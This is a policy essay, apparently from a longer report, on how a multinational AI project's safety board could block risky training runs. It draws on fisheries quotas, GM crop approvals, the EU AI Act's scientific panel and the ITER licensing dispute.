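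Suppose the board spends three weeks trying to make a model help design a pathogen, and fails. It could conclude that the model lacks the ability, or assume that a determined attacker with a year to try would succeed. Depending on that assumption, it might honestly report a risk of 0.1% or of 5%. The board's assumption would then largely settle whether governments find the risk acceptable. A government that wanted the run to go ahead, but did not want to defend a 5% risk in public, would have a strong reason to press the experts for the lower figure.

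A charter could address part of this by having governments make the value judgements early. They would approve a limit on acceptable risk, and guidelines on what the board should assume when data are missing, before they knew which run the rules would stop. The board would then apply the rules to each case. This leaves elected politicians the decision for which they are most needed and still binds them later. The rules would be hard to apply, because AI testing changes quickly and estimates of unprecedented harms are rough. If the limit were 1%, competent experts could often argue that the risk was above or below it.

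### Comparing the mistakes

Whoever holds blocking power can make two mistakes, which are to let a bad run go ahead and to stop a good one. In the illustrative example, letting every bad run through costs 20 per decision on average, and stopping every good run costs 9.8. The expected loss is therefore

20 × (share of bad runs missed) + 9.8 × (share of good runs stopped).

Assume that a board stops 80% of bad runs and 20% of good ones, while governments, which know less and gain more from going ahead, stop 40% of bad runs and 10% of good ones.

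| Who can stop a run | Bad runs missed | Good runs stopped | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (every run goes ahead) | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Every run stops | 0% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Board alone | 20% | 20% | 4 + 1.96 = 5.96 |
| Governments alone | 60% | 10% | 12 + 0.98 = 12.98 |
| Either the board or the governments | 12% | 28% | 2.4 + 2.74 = 5.14 |
| Only both together | 68% | 2% | 13.6 + 0.2 = 13.80 |

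The last two rows assume that the board and the governments make mistakes independently. If either can stop a run, a bad run goes ahead only when both miss it, or 20% × 60% = 12% of the time. A good run goes ahead only when both accept it, or 80% × 90% = 72% of the time, so they stop 28% of good runs. If both must agree to stop a run, they stop 80% × 40% = 32% of bad runs and 20% × 10% = 2% of good ones.

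A charter can create the arrangement in the last row by accident. If a simple majority of governments can override the board, a run stops only when the board refuses it and the governments agree with the refusal. The board's good judgement is then almost wasted, and the result is slightly worse than leaving the decision to governments alone.

The error rates are invented, so the example cannot prove that boards judge better than governments. It is more useful for showing what happens when both have a veto. Adding a government veto to the board's saves 1.6, because governments catch some of the bad runs that the board misses, but loses 0.78 by stopping good runs that the board would have allowed. If governments wrongly stopped more than about 20% of good runs, perhaps to protect their own companies, the extra veto would do more harm than good.

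The assumption of independent mistakes is also generous, because the board and the governments would probably read the same test results, written by the same staff. If the governments caught only bad runs that the board also caught, and wrongly stopped only good runs that it also stopped, the second veto would change nothing, and the loss would be 5.96, as with the board alone. Requiring both to agree before stopping a run would then give a loss of 12.98, as with governments alone.

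The result is worse if the governments miss the same dangers as the board, because both rely on the same tests, but stop different good runs for commercial reasons. The loss is then 4 + 2.74 = 6.74, higher than with the board alone. A second veto is therefore much more useful if its holder has its own source of evidence. Nine governments that want a useful veto should pay for a testing team that does not report to the board or to the project's managers.

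The ranking also depends on how dangerous the runs are. If the chance of harm is 0.2% instead of 2%, the best of these rules is to require both sides to agree to a stop, with an average loss of 1.56 per decision. The average loss is 2 if every run goes ahead, 2.4 if the board decides alone, and 3.03 if either side can stop a run. A strict rule that suits a dangerous model would waste a good deal of value on an ordinary one, which is another reason to let the board block runs only once models are capable enough.

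The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much willingness to join should count. If insisting on a board made the project collapse, and its members then went ahead with every run on their own, the loss would be 20. The loss with governments in charge is 12.98, halfway between that and the 5.96 loss with a board, so the board is better on average only if the chance of collapse is below 50%. Negotiators could reasonably disagree about that chance, but a small risk of losing a member would not justify giving up the board.

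Some harms are irreversible, which the averages do not reflect. A project that makes many decisions can accept an occasional bad one if the losses even out over time, but they cannot even out after a catastrophe that ends the project or much more than the project. This favours more caution than the table suggests.

### What studies of independent agencies find

No one has data on AI safety boards, but political scientists have studied whether legal independence changes how regulators behave. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) examined 87 agencies in 17 West European countries, in fields including finance, energy, medicines and food safety. It scored each agency's legal independence based on provisions such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal and bans on holding other public offices.

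Actual independence is harder to observe. Hanretty and Koop inferred it from the careers of 321 agency heads, measuring how often a new head took over within six months of a change of government and how long heads stayed in the job. An agency whose head leaves after every election is probably not very independent.

Legal independence modestly increased actual independence. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the agencies differ) in legal independence raised the score for actual independence by about 0.2, roughly a quarter of that score's standard deviation. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect. Greece would have needed both Norway's rule of law and one of the strongest agency statutes in the sample to make its financial regulator as independent as Germany's.

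Even this modest effect is somewhat fragile. The simple correlation between legal and actual independence was only 0.03, and the relationship appeared only after Hanretty and Koop adjusted for other differences, such as the rule of law. It was also not statistically significant at conventional levels when they counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six. A long-serving head may also be obedient rather than independent, although they found little sign of this among the 26 who had served for twelve years or more.

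The importance of the rule of law is a problem for a joint AI project, because a new international organisation has no established habit of obeying its own charter. Strong wording in the charter may therefore protect a safety board less than it would protect a regulator in Norway. In the same study, agencies were also more independent in countries where more political actors had to agree before the government could act. A safety board might benefit in the same way if punishing it required the consent of many member states.

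Koop and Hanretty later examined whether independence leads to better decisions in *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (2018). They studied competition authorities, which police mergers and cartels, in 30 OECD countries, using 315 yearly ratings from 2005 to 2014 on a scale of up to five stars. A trade publication based the ratings on a survey of competition lawyers, economists and other users, and on its editors' judgement.

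An authority that was average in every respect had a 20% chance of receiving at least four stars. Raising its legal independence into the top fifth increased that chance to just over 40%, a larger effect than adding 100 staff. Raising its formal accountability to politicians into the top fifth lowered the chance to 11.6%, although this effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

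The accountability result does not show that boards should escape scrutiny. Koop and Hanretty measured duties such as sending annual plans, budgets and reports to politicians. Those duties take up staff time and may bring back political pressure. Majone recommends a quite different duty, which is to explain each refusal.

The result on independence is also weaker evidence about the choice between experts and governments than it first appears. Koop and Hanretty left out authorities that formed part of a ministry, so they compared more independent agencies with less independent ones and did not test whether an agency decides better than a minister. The ratings reflect the opinions of people who deal with the authorities professionally, and only about one in seven of the experts the publication identified answered its survey. Competition authorities handle many cases and can learn from their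 mistakes, whereas an AI board might make a few very large decisions and never find out whether a run it refused would have been safe.

Together, the two studies give moderate support to the claim that legal independence contributes to good regulation, but much less to the claim that a well-written charter is enough to ensure it.

### Testing the case for a binding veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, which is about the military use of AI research, argues that a veto must be binding to work. Its proposed veto would cover the transfer and deployment of research rather than training runs. It would apply only above thresholds set in advance and would come with appeals and protection against retaliation.

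The paper includes a simple mathematical model in which responsibility shrinks as more people share it. With n people or bodies in the chain and a 95% chance of coordination for each additional one, the enforceable share of responsibility is 0.95^(n−1) ÷ n, or about 13% for a chain of six. A binding veto raises the share to 100% by assumption, but a nine-state project would have to worry about whether a veto could be fully enforced.

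The historical analogies are more informative, although they do not all support an expert board.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and can decline to declare that a country is complying with its obligations. The paper treats this as a kind of veto but acknowledges that the IAEA cannot impose sanctions. The agency refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members can shield themselves and their allies. A country can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did in 2003. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, whereas some forecasts had expected twenty or thirty by the 1980s, so the treaty may well have slowed their spread. But under this system, experts report violations and governments decide whether to act.

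Export controls resemble an expert board even less. A company that wants to sell certain military or sensitive technology abroad needs a licence from its government, which may take technical advice but has the power to refuse.

Research ethics boards are the closest match. In the United States, a federally funded study involving human subjects cannot begin until a board of scientists, ethicists and community representatives has approved it. A joint AI project could use the same kind of approval rule. The board can also halt a study later. However, these boards have authority only over risks to the people taking part, and the main reason to worry about a frontier model is harm to outsiders. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* would address this by giving the communities most exposed to a technology a share of the veto, alongside technical experts. In a joint AI project, that could mean seats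 for people from countries that are not members.

Ethics boards also have the backing of a national government. An institution that ignores its board breaks federal rules and can lose its research funding. The nine states would have to create similar backing themselves, for example by agreeing in advance that money and computing time stop automatically when the safety board refuses a run.

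## What happens when experts advise and governments decide

Governments that will not let outside experts block a training run may still accept an advisory board as a compromise. Petropoulos and colleagues probably intend this for their European institute. The European Union has long set fishing quotas and approved genetically modified crops in roughly this way, so there is a record of what governments do with advice they are free to reject.

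### Fishing quotas

The EU manages most Atlantic fish stocks mainly through annual catch limits in tonnes. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, first assesses the important stocks and recommends a limit for each. It aims for the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can support year after year. A separate committee studies the economic and social effects. The European Commission then consults fishing companies and environmental groups, negotiates with countries such as Norway that fish the same stocks, and proposes limits. National fisheries ministers agree on the binding limits over about three days of private talks.

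Past catches determine each country's share of a fishing limit. A minister who wants more fish for boats at home therefore usually has to raise the limit for every country with a share, so the other ministers have little reason to object.

*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared the advice with the catch limits ministers set in about 1,500 decisions from 2001 to 2015. Ministers set limits above the advice in roughly seven cases out of ten. The excess averaged 20% of the advised catch, or about 470,000 tonnes a year. It shrank from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but the proportion of limits above the advice barely changed.

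Governments departed from the expert advice most where following it would have hurt them most. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments over catch limits were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country". Spain and Portugal, which would have had to make the deepest cuts, of roughly a quarter, received limits 37% above the advice on average. Across 15 countries, the size of the advised cut accounted for just over half of the variation in how far limits exceeded the advice. Part of this relationship is circular, because an excessive limit one year makes the next year's advised cut larger. Still, a nine-state AI project should expect its governments to be least receptive to advice against the runs they want most.

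In 2013 the EU reformed its fisheries law to require sustainable fishing rates for all stocks by 2015 where possible, and by 2020 at the latest. Ministers missed the deadline but moved closer to the advice. According to *Taking stock 2024* (2024) by ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation that has sued the ministers over quotas, the share of catch limits above the advice fell from 48% in 2020 to 24% in 2024. These figures do not continue the series from Carpenter and colleagues, because they cover a different set of stocks. It is also hard to tell how much the reform achieved, because the excess was already shrinking before 2013, and since Brexit the EU has had to negotiate most of its former Atlantic limits with the UK.

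In the newest figures, how often ministers follow scientific advice on catch limits varies by region. The European Commission (2025) reported that ministers set 81% of the EU-managed Atlantic limits for 2026 in line with advice on maximum sustainable yield. According to the campaign group Blue Marine Foundation, only 42% of the limits that the UK negotiates, many of them for stocks it shares with the EU, followed the advice for 2026, down from 46% a year earlier. In the Baltic, ministers have sometimes set stricter limits than scientists advised. The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026) reports that they raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71% for 2027 but stayed below the recommended level.

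ClientEarth's analysis found that in 2024, fishing limits followed scientific advice for 80% of stocks with a full assessment, but for only 56% of stocks where scientists lacked the data for one and gave precautionary advice instead. This is the analysis's most worrying result for an AI project, because a safety board would nearly always be giving precautionary advice. It would often be unable to say more than that it could not rule out a danger. Governments may well give such advice less weight than the overall fishing figures suggest.

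Governments also find it hard to accept advice to stop altogether. For 2026, ICES recommended catching no cod in the North Sea and adjacent waters. The EU, the UK and Norway agreed on 14,034 tonnes, according to *North Sea cod quota negotiations ignore scientific advice for zero catch* (2025). The usual argument for such exceptions is that boats catch several species at once, so a ban on one can close the fishery for all of them. An AI board that advised against starting a run would probably face similar requests for a smaller run or a limited exception. That compromise makes sense if the danger grows gradually with the size of the run, but much less if the model could acquire a dangerous ability at some unknown point.

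The EU abandoned scientific advice on mackerel catches after its competitors ignored it. In December 2025 the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a catch limit 71% above the advice. The EU at first set a provisional limit in line with the advice, but in March 2026 it adopted the higher figure to "restore level playing field", according to the European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026). Catches had already exceeded the advice by an average of 39% over 15 years, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*, and the stock had fallen below its critical threshold. Governments in a joint AI project might also abandon expert advice if they saw a rival start a larger run, and a binding board could stop only the project's own run, not the rival's.

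The scientists can be wrong too. Researchers at the German ocean research centre GEOMAR argue that official assessments systematically overestimate the size of fish stocks. Fish Focus describes their "overfishing ratchet", in which ICES recommends too large a catch, the Commission often proposes a larger one, and ministers approve that or add to it. Rainer Froese, who led the analysis, wants an institution as independent as a central bank to take over, according to the science news service idw. The Thünen Institute's *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?* questions whether that would work and points out that the analysis relies on selected examples. If Froese is right about the assessments, giving the existing advisers a veto would fix only part of the problem.

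Fisheries ministers make dozens of these decisions every year, and scientists can assess the stocks again before the next round. A depleted stock may recover if ministers correct the mistake in time. They took well over a decade to move closer to the advice, and the delay did harm, but they were still able to change course. A joint AI project would involve few large decisions, and its harms could be irreversible, so governments might not get that chance. The fishing record is good evidence of how governments treat inconvenient advice, but it doesn't show that they would learn fast enough in an AI project.

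### Genetically modified crops

Governments have often been more cautious than experts about genetically modified crops. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises on whether a crop is safe. If its opinion is favourable, the European Commission can propose approval, and a committee of member states votes. Under the current rules, a decision needs a qualified majority, meaning 55% of the states with 65% of the EU's population. If there is no qualified majority for or against, an appeal committee votes, as the Council of ministers used to do. If the appeal committee doesn't reach a qualified majority either, the Commission decides.

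Governments rarely decided the matter themselves. The table combines votes from the European Commission's 2015 review of the procedure with January 2017 counts from the campaign site GMWatch. All the votes were on whether to allow a crop to be grown, and none produced a qualified majority.

| Crop | Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amflora potato | 2007 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Maize 1507 | 2014 | 5 | 19 | 4 |
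| Maize MON810 (renewal) | 2017 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Maize 1507 and maize Bt11 (same result for each) | 2017 | 8 | 13 | 7 |

In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed maize 1507, but under the weighted voting of the time they held only 210 of 352 votes, too few to reject it. In 2017, approving the same maize required at least 16 states, and it would have had only 15 even if all seven abstaining governments had voted yes.

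More evidence was unlikely to break the deadlock, because some governments voted the same way whatever the crop. Between 2003 and 2015, Finland and the Netherlands always voted for approval and Austria always voted against, according to Seed World. Letting countries opt out did not break the deadlock either. By January 2017, 19 member states had used a new right to ban genetically modified crops on all or part of their territory, according to CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017), but the vote still failed.

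The Commission could decide after a failed vote, but it did not always do so promptly. It approved the Amflora potato in 2010, three years after the Council vote, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013 because of procedural mistakes. Maize 1507 was back before a committee in 2017, three years after the governments failed to decide on it. In 2015 farmers in the EU could grow only one genetically modified crop, MON810, and the EU had authorised only three since 1990, according to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015).

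The voting rule that held up cultivation for years did little to stop imports, because so much depended on what the Commission did after the vote failed. *Thirty six objections and counting*, by the European Parliament group Greens/EFA, lists 36 objections that the Parliament passed from December 2015 onwards, 32 of them against imports for food and feed. In 34 of the 36 cases, the governments had failed to reach a qualified majority in favour. Greens/EFA complains that the objections were "in vain".

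Governments may have been lax about fish partly because a lower catch limit costs fishing crews money this year, while the benefit comes later. They may have been strict about crops partly because refusing a modified crop might do a government little political harm if few of its farmers want to grow it, while approval can anger voters. Governments in a joint AI project could behave both ways. They might readily approve a training run that could bring an economic or military advantage, then hesitate over a public release that frightens voters. In that case, experts would be most useful as a check before training.

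We cannot tell from the crop votes whether the governments or EFSA judged better. A government may accept that a crop is safe to eat and still oppose it for other reasons, and nobody observes the harm or benefit of a crop that farmers never planted. The EU could also approve a delayed crop later, as would be true of many AI releases. If a mistaken approval could be catastrophic and a mistaken refusal would only delay a release by a year, years of deadlock seem easier to justify than they do for maize.

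### The EU's AI panel

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 to advise national authorities and its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. Members serve renewable two-year terms, publish declarations of their interests and may not take instructions from anyone (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

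The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if a model seems to meet the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Suspicion is enough for an alert, but a simple majority of the panel must support it, which means 31 votes if all 60 members vote.

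An alert allows the Commission to demand documents from the company, evaluate the model and request safety measures, but does not oblige it to do so. Under Article 90 of the Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), the Commission "may" use these powers after informing the AI Board, where the member states sit. The governments hear about the alert but do not vote on it. The experts cannot investigate a company on their own authority. If a third of them want more information, they can ask the Commission to request it, but the AI Office can refuse.

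No alert appears to have become public by early December 2026, so there is no known case of the Commission responding to one. Under the implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the panel sends alerts through a secure interface, so outsiders might not learn of one immediately. The panel had also existed for only six months. If it had sent no alerts, the experts may have seen no serious risk, lacked the information to identify one, or been unable to agree.

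In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its scientific panel for a year, starting that August, until the Commission gained its full investigative powers (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). The panel had no members for ten of those twelve months. A project that depends on expert warnings should appoint the experts before it starts a large run.

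The alert is still a useful model for a joint project, because a danger may emerge halfway through a training run, when no vote is scheduled. But an advisory board would need more power than the Act gives the panel. A charter could require the managers to pause the run for, say, 72 hours after an alert, and require the governments to answer it in writing before work resumes. The governments could still allow the run to continue against the experts' advice, but not simply by failing to respond.

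### Publishing the advice and answering it

ICES publishes its recommendations, so outsiders can work out how far ministers departed from them. Ministers still exceeded the advice year after year, but publication let researchers document the pattern and gave ClientEarth something precise to challenge in court.

Even when advice is published, it is difficult to compare with the decision. ICES often assesses fish in one area while ministers set limits for another. Carpenter and colleagues formally asked the Commission how it converted one into the other but did not get an explanation, so they made their own assumptions. The UK government's *Assessing the sustainability of fishing catch limits for 2026* also warns that the mismatch leaves the results open to interpretation. An AI board could avoid this by giving its opinion on the exact proposal the governments are considering, including the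 maximum computing power, the safeguards and the permitted uses. If it advised only "caution about further scaling", governments could start a run three times larger than the last and say they had followed the advice.

The board should also publish its opinion early enough for people to discuss it before governments decide. According to the European Commission, ICES delivered advice on some stocks for the 2026 fishing quotas between 28 May and 27 June 2025, and ministers decided in December. It might not be possible to delay a training run for six months, but even two weeks would give outside experts time to find mistakes. The board could publish its conclusion and withhold details that would help someone misuse the model.

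Governments' positions need publishing too. In 2019 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the secrecy of the quota talks was maladministration. ClientEarth reported that, five years later, the Council had still not followed her recommendation to publish the documents as soon as member states received them. Carpenter and colleagues had to infer which ministers had pushed for higher limits by looking at which countries had gained. In a nine-state project, publishing each government's vote would at least let its voters see whether it had gone against the experts.

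A duty to give reasons goes further, because the governments would have to answer the experts' findings. For example, ICES advised catching no cod in 2022 in the Kattegat, a strait between Denmark and Sweden, but the Council of ministers allowed 97 tonnes. The Council explained that a complete ban could close the valuable Norway lobster fishery, where boats catch cod by accident. It had also reduced the lobster catch limit and required more selective nets. ClientEarth replied that the permitted lobster fishing would still bring up 340 to 410 tonnes of cod.

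In *ClientEarth AISBL v Council of the European Union* (2025), the General Court sided with the Council. It held that the 2020 deadline was strict for the main target stocks but left ministers some discretion over fish caught by accident. It also allowed the Council to assume that boats would obey the rules on landing and counting their catch, although Commission audits had found poor enforcement. A government could similarly defend a risky training run by assuming that every safeguard will work. The charter should therefore require written reasons to address any evidence that the safeguards might fail.

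Those reasons must come before the run starts. The Court ruled in June 2025, nearly two and a half years after the fishing year in question ended. A ruling that late might improve future quotas, but it would not help if an AI model had already caused irreversible harm.

### When the vote fails

Under their agreement, the EU and the UK are supposed to settle the catch limits for their shared fish stocks by 10 December. If they have no deal by 20 December, each must set provisional limits at the level ICES advises. In 2021 they reached a deal on 21 December, one day too late, and provisional limits applied for the first three months of 2022.

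Under this rule the experts' answer applies in a deadlock, whereas with crops the decision passes to the Commission, which also drafted the proposal. A joint AI project that copied the crop process would let its managers decide on their own training run whenever the governments failed to agree, and few outsiders would trust that decision.

The table shows how a charter could treat a deadlock among the nine governments.

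| Rule for a failed vote | Board advises yes | Board advises no |
|---|---|---|
| The run needs the governments' approval | Run does not start | Run does not start |
| The managers decide | Managers choose | Managers choose |
| The board's advice applies | Run starts | Run does not start |

Requiring the governments' approval is the safest of these rules if the only concern is a dangerous run. But it lets a few governments block a run the experts consider safe, much as they have blocked crops. Letting the board's advice apply avoids that problem but allows a run to start without the support of enough governments. A charter could let the board's advice apply for modest increases in computing power and require the governments' approval for very large ones.

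The board's influence would then depend partly on the voting threshold. If a decision either way needs six of the nine governments, the board's advice stands when they split five to four, whereas with a threshold of five the majority can disregard it. Raising the threshold therefore gives an advisory board more power without giving it a veto.

The fallback has to be clear enough to apply without another negotiation. ClientEarth alleged that the provisional catch limits for early 2022 exceeded the scientific advice despite the rule, but the Court did not decide this because final limits had replaced the provisional ones. For an AI project, the board should state before the vote exactly what may happen if governments fail to agree, including whether preparatory training can continue.

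## Giving the board the legal power, evidence and means to stop work

A safety board with no police of its own needs another way to make the nine-state project's managers obey its refusals. Nuclear and aviation regulators seldom face open defiance, mainly because laws back their decisions.

### Why companies obey nuclear and aviation regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. The Atomic Energy Act makes it illegal to run one without a licence, so the NRC can keep a dangerous plant off by withholding the licence, without having to issue a ban. The plant also stays off while the commissioners are still debating.

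The company has to prove its case. It submits a safety analysis, which the NRC's staff question, and it bears the burden of proof if opponents contest the licence at a hearing. Permission can also come in steps. In November 2026 the NRC allowed X-energy and Dow Chemical to start building four reactors in Texas, after a review of less than 18 months. Martucci (2026) notes in *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction* that the plant does not yet have an operating licence. The companies could therefore spend billions of dollars building it and not be allowed to operate it.

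The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own inspectors, with offices at every operating commercial nuclear plant. They can go where they need to, so the NRC does not have to rely on what the companies report. In March 1987, after learning that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. It stayed shut for about two years.

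A company that ignored such an order would face fines, and the government could ask a federal court for an injunction or prosecute the people responsible. Defiance also makes little business sense, since a utility that lost its licence could not use its expensive plant. A company that thinks the NRC has broken the law can take it to court.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does a similar job across many countries. Under a 2018 EU regulation, it certifies aircraft designs, and airlines generally cannot carry passengers in an aircraft of an uncertified design. Member states and the European Commission sit on EASA's Management Board, which adopts the budget and appoints the Executive Director, but they do not vote on certificates. The Executive Director is responsible for those decisions and may not take instructions from any government. A manufacturer can appeal to an independent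 Board of Appeal and then to the EU's courts, but an appeal does not automatically suspend the decision. EASA has also acted independently of foreign regulators, for example by grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, a day before the American authorities did.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has no police, so it relies on national aviation authorities to issue certificates for individual aircraft and ground uncertified ones. These authorities must do so because EU regulations apply directly as law in every member state.

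The nine governments would share no such law. A refusal by the board based only on their charter might bind the governments under international law, but a manager who ignored it might not be committing an offence in any country. Each country with a data centre would therefore need its own statute banning large training runs without the board's licence.

### How the French regulator stopped ITER's assembly

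The closest precedent for a joint AI project is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026) lists seven members: China, the EU (through Euratom, its nuclear energy community), India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States.

ITER's members accepted the law of the host country, France, instead of creating their own safety board. The text of ITER's founding agreement accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). Article 14 of the agreement requires ITER to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. ITER has the usual immunities of an international organisation, but under the agreement they do not reduce this duty.

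The other members can't easily undo that choice. When the ITER Council fails to reach consensus, it settles many questions by weighted vote, but any decision related to Article 14 needs Euratom's consent. An amendment needs ratification by all seven members. Even together, the six non-European members could not exempt the project from French safety law without Euratom's consent.

France authorised the ITER reactor in 2012. A year later its nuclear safety authority, then called ASN, set binding requirements, including a hold point before the assembly of the reactor's core. Perrier (2022), who was ITER's head of safety, explains in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that ASN wanted to control the welding of the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion takes place. ITER considers that step irreversible.

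ITER applied for permission on 1 February 2021, which gave ASN a year to examine the file. A week before the deadline, ASN's president replied that he could not release the hold point and that assembly could not begin.

Several of the grounds in ASN (2022) concerned radiation. ITER expected more neutrons over the reactor's life than the design limit allowed. ITER's radiation maps did not show that people would be safe, partly because they did not properly account for materials becoming radioactive under neutron bombardment. ITER had also reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release.

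Other grounds concerned whether the concrete slab under the reactor could carry the load. ASN had let ITER pour the slab in 2014 but had asked for proof, before any equipment went in, that the load would not be too great. ITER had not finished designing the heavy radiation shielding that the slab has to support. Its model of the building also left out recent design changes, the most extreme earthquake that ASN wanted it to consider, and a defect that engineers had already found on site, where the slab had come away from some of its earthquake bearings.

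The last objection was that the first two vessel sections were the wrong shape at the edges, so ITER could not be sure that its methods for welding them and inspecting the welds would work.

Fixing one of these problems could make another worse. Thicker shielding, for example, protects workers but adds weight to the slab. ASN therefore recommended a thorough review of the whole design, preferably with outside experts, before ITER applied again with a complete new file. It also urged ITER to avoid any hard-to-reverse work on the misshapen sections.

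ITER at first played down the refusal. In February 2022 Perrier wrote that it had not affected the assembly schedule, and that ITER hoped to send key answers by the middle of the year. Then ITER found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which keep heat away from the superconducting magnets. It had already lowered one module into the assembly pit and planned to correct the vessel's shape there. ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, explained in World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* that the module had to come out again because of the cracked pipes. Removing it would have been much harder if ITER had welded it to its neighbour.

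*Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025) reports that ITER resumed assembling modules in September 2024. First plasma was due in 2025 under the old schedule. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* puts the initial phase of operations in 2035. The dates are not directly comparable, because the 2025 test would have used a current of only 100 kiloamperes, while the new first phase is meant to reach 150 times that.

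The French refusal explains only part of this delay. ITER Organization (2024) blamed overly optimistic planning and quality problems in design, manufacturing and project culture. Nuclear Engineering International also cites the pandemic and the negotiations with ASN over a new licensing approach. ITER would have had to repair the cracked pipes whatever ASN decided, and nobody can say how long the project would have taken if ASN had agreed in 2022.

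ITER also replaced beryllium with tungsten as the armour on the reactor's inner wall, and it will start with a temporary wall that better withstands sudden losses of control over the plasma. Barabaschi gives engineering reasons for these changes, including tungsten's higher melting point, so the regulator does not deserve credit for the whole redesign.

The licensing dispute has more to do with a change in how ITER argues that the reactor is safe. In 2022 ASN wanted a finished design and complete proof. ITER has since found it difficult to produce a conclusive safety case for the reactor's whole life, so it proposes to make the case in stages, using what it learns in each phase of operation to justify the next. ASNR, which replaced ASN in 2025, is waiting for more information before it decides whether this is acceptable.

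The regulator has also accepted some of ITER's arguments. In April 2026 ASNR agreed to exclude the vacuum vessel from pressure equipment rules, because electromagnetic forces affect its design more than coolant pressure does. The ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) welcomes the decision, which the members expect to save time and money.

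The hold point is still in force, so ITER cannot start assembling the nine modules into a vessel until ASNR agrees. ITER lowered the seventh module into the pit in late November 2026, and the last two should follow by about mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). ITER planned to apply again in 2026, but ASNR does not appear to have publicly released the hold point by early December, nearly five years after the refusal.

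### Borrowing the host state's law

ASN did not belong to ITER, and the ITER Council could not dismiss or outvote ASN's commissioners. ASN refused permission for a project that seven members wanted, including the EU, to which France belongs. This is good evidence that a regulator outside a joint project can stop it. The nine-state project could do the same by placing its safety board under the law of the country that hosts the data centre.

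France's means of enforcement were weaker than they look. Its agreement with ITER makes ITER's premises inviolable (Journal officiel de la République française, *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008*, 2008). The agreement provides for five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year, to which the Director-General has consented in advance, and for more if inspectors find a problem. ASNR carried out five inspections in 2025, the original minimum. The agreement also protects ITER from most lawsuits and from seizure of its property, so if ITER had started welding anyway, France would probably have struggled to stop it through the courts.

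ITER still had good reason to obey, since it will need further permits before it can run the reactor. A joint AI project might not depend on the regulator in this way. Once it has trained the model, it has most of what it wanted, so the threat of losing a later permit may not deter it. Its members should therefore use the charter to waive the project's immunity, at least for court orders that enforce a safety refusal.

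Under its agreement with France, ITER can import goods free of most restrictions, but restrictions that comply with French safety law still apply. A country that hosted a data centre could keep a similar right to restrict imports of AI chips, and use it to stop deliveries to a project that defied the board.

ITER's experience is also useful for deciding where to put a hold point. ASN wrote in 2022 that assembly could not begin, but the regulator treats positioning the modules as preparation, so ITER has since lowered seven of them into the pit. This allows useful work to continue, and ITER can still lift a module out. But when ASNR decides, nearly all the modules will be in place, and a refusal will be much more expensive than it would have been in 2022. An AI project might similarly install the chips, prepare the data and train a smaller version of the model before asking the board for permission.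 The charter should state which of these steps need a release. It should also provide for the board to give an opinion on the plan before the project spends most of the money.

A larger problem is that the host may want the run to go ahead, as the United States might under Forethought's plan. An American regulator's refusal would then be strong evidence that something was wrong, but its approval would reassure the other eight governments much less. They might also fear that the host would use its safety law to block a run for commercial or diplomatic reasons. ITER's members could look at decades of French nuclear regulation before accepting it, but no country has a comparable record of licensing frontier AI.

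If the data centres were spread across several countries and one regulator refused a training run, managers could move it to a country with a more lenient regulator. CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border, has two host states, and its *Draft Agreement between the Government of the French Republic, the Federal Council* covers radiation protection and safety in one agreement between the laboratory and both countries. A joint AI project could go further and require every host to enforce a refusal by the board, wherever the managers had planned to train the model.

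### Experts who can inspect but not forbid

The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, but it doesn't license reactors and can't order a power station to close, even if its experts think the station is dangerous. It publishes safety standards and reviews safety in countries that invite it. People who want an international regulator for AI often take the IAEA as their model, but it would be a poor one for a board that has to stop a training run.

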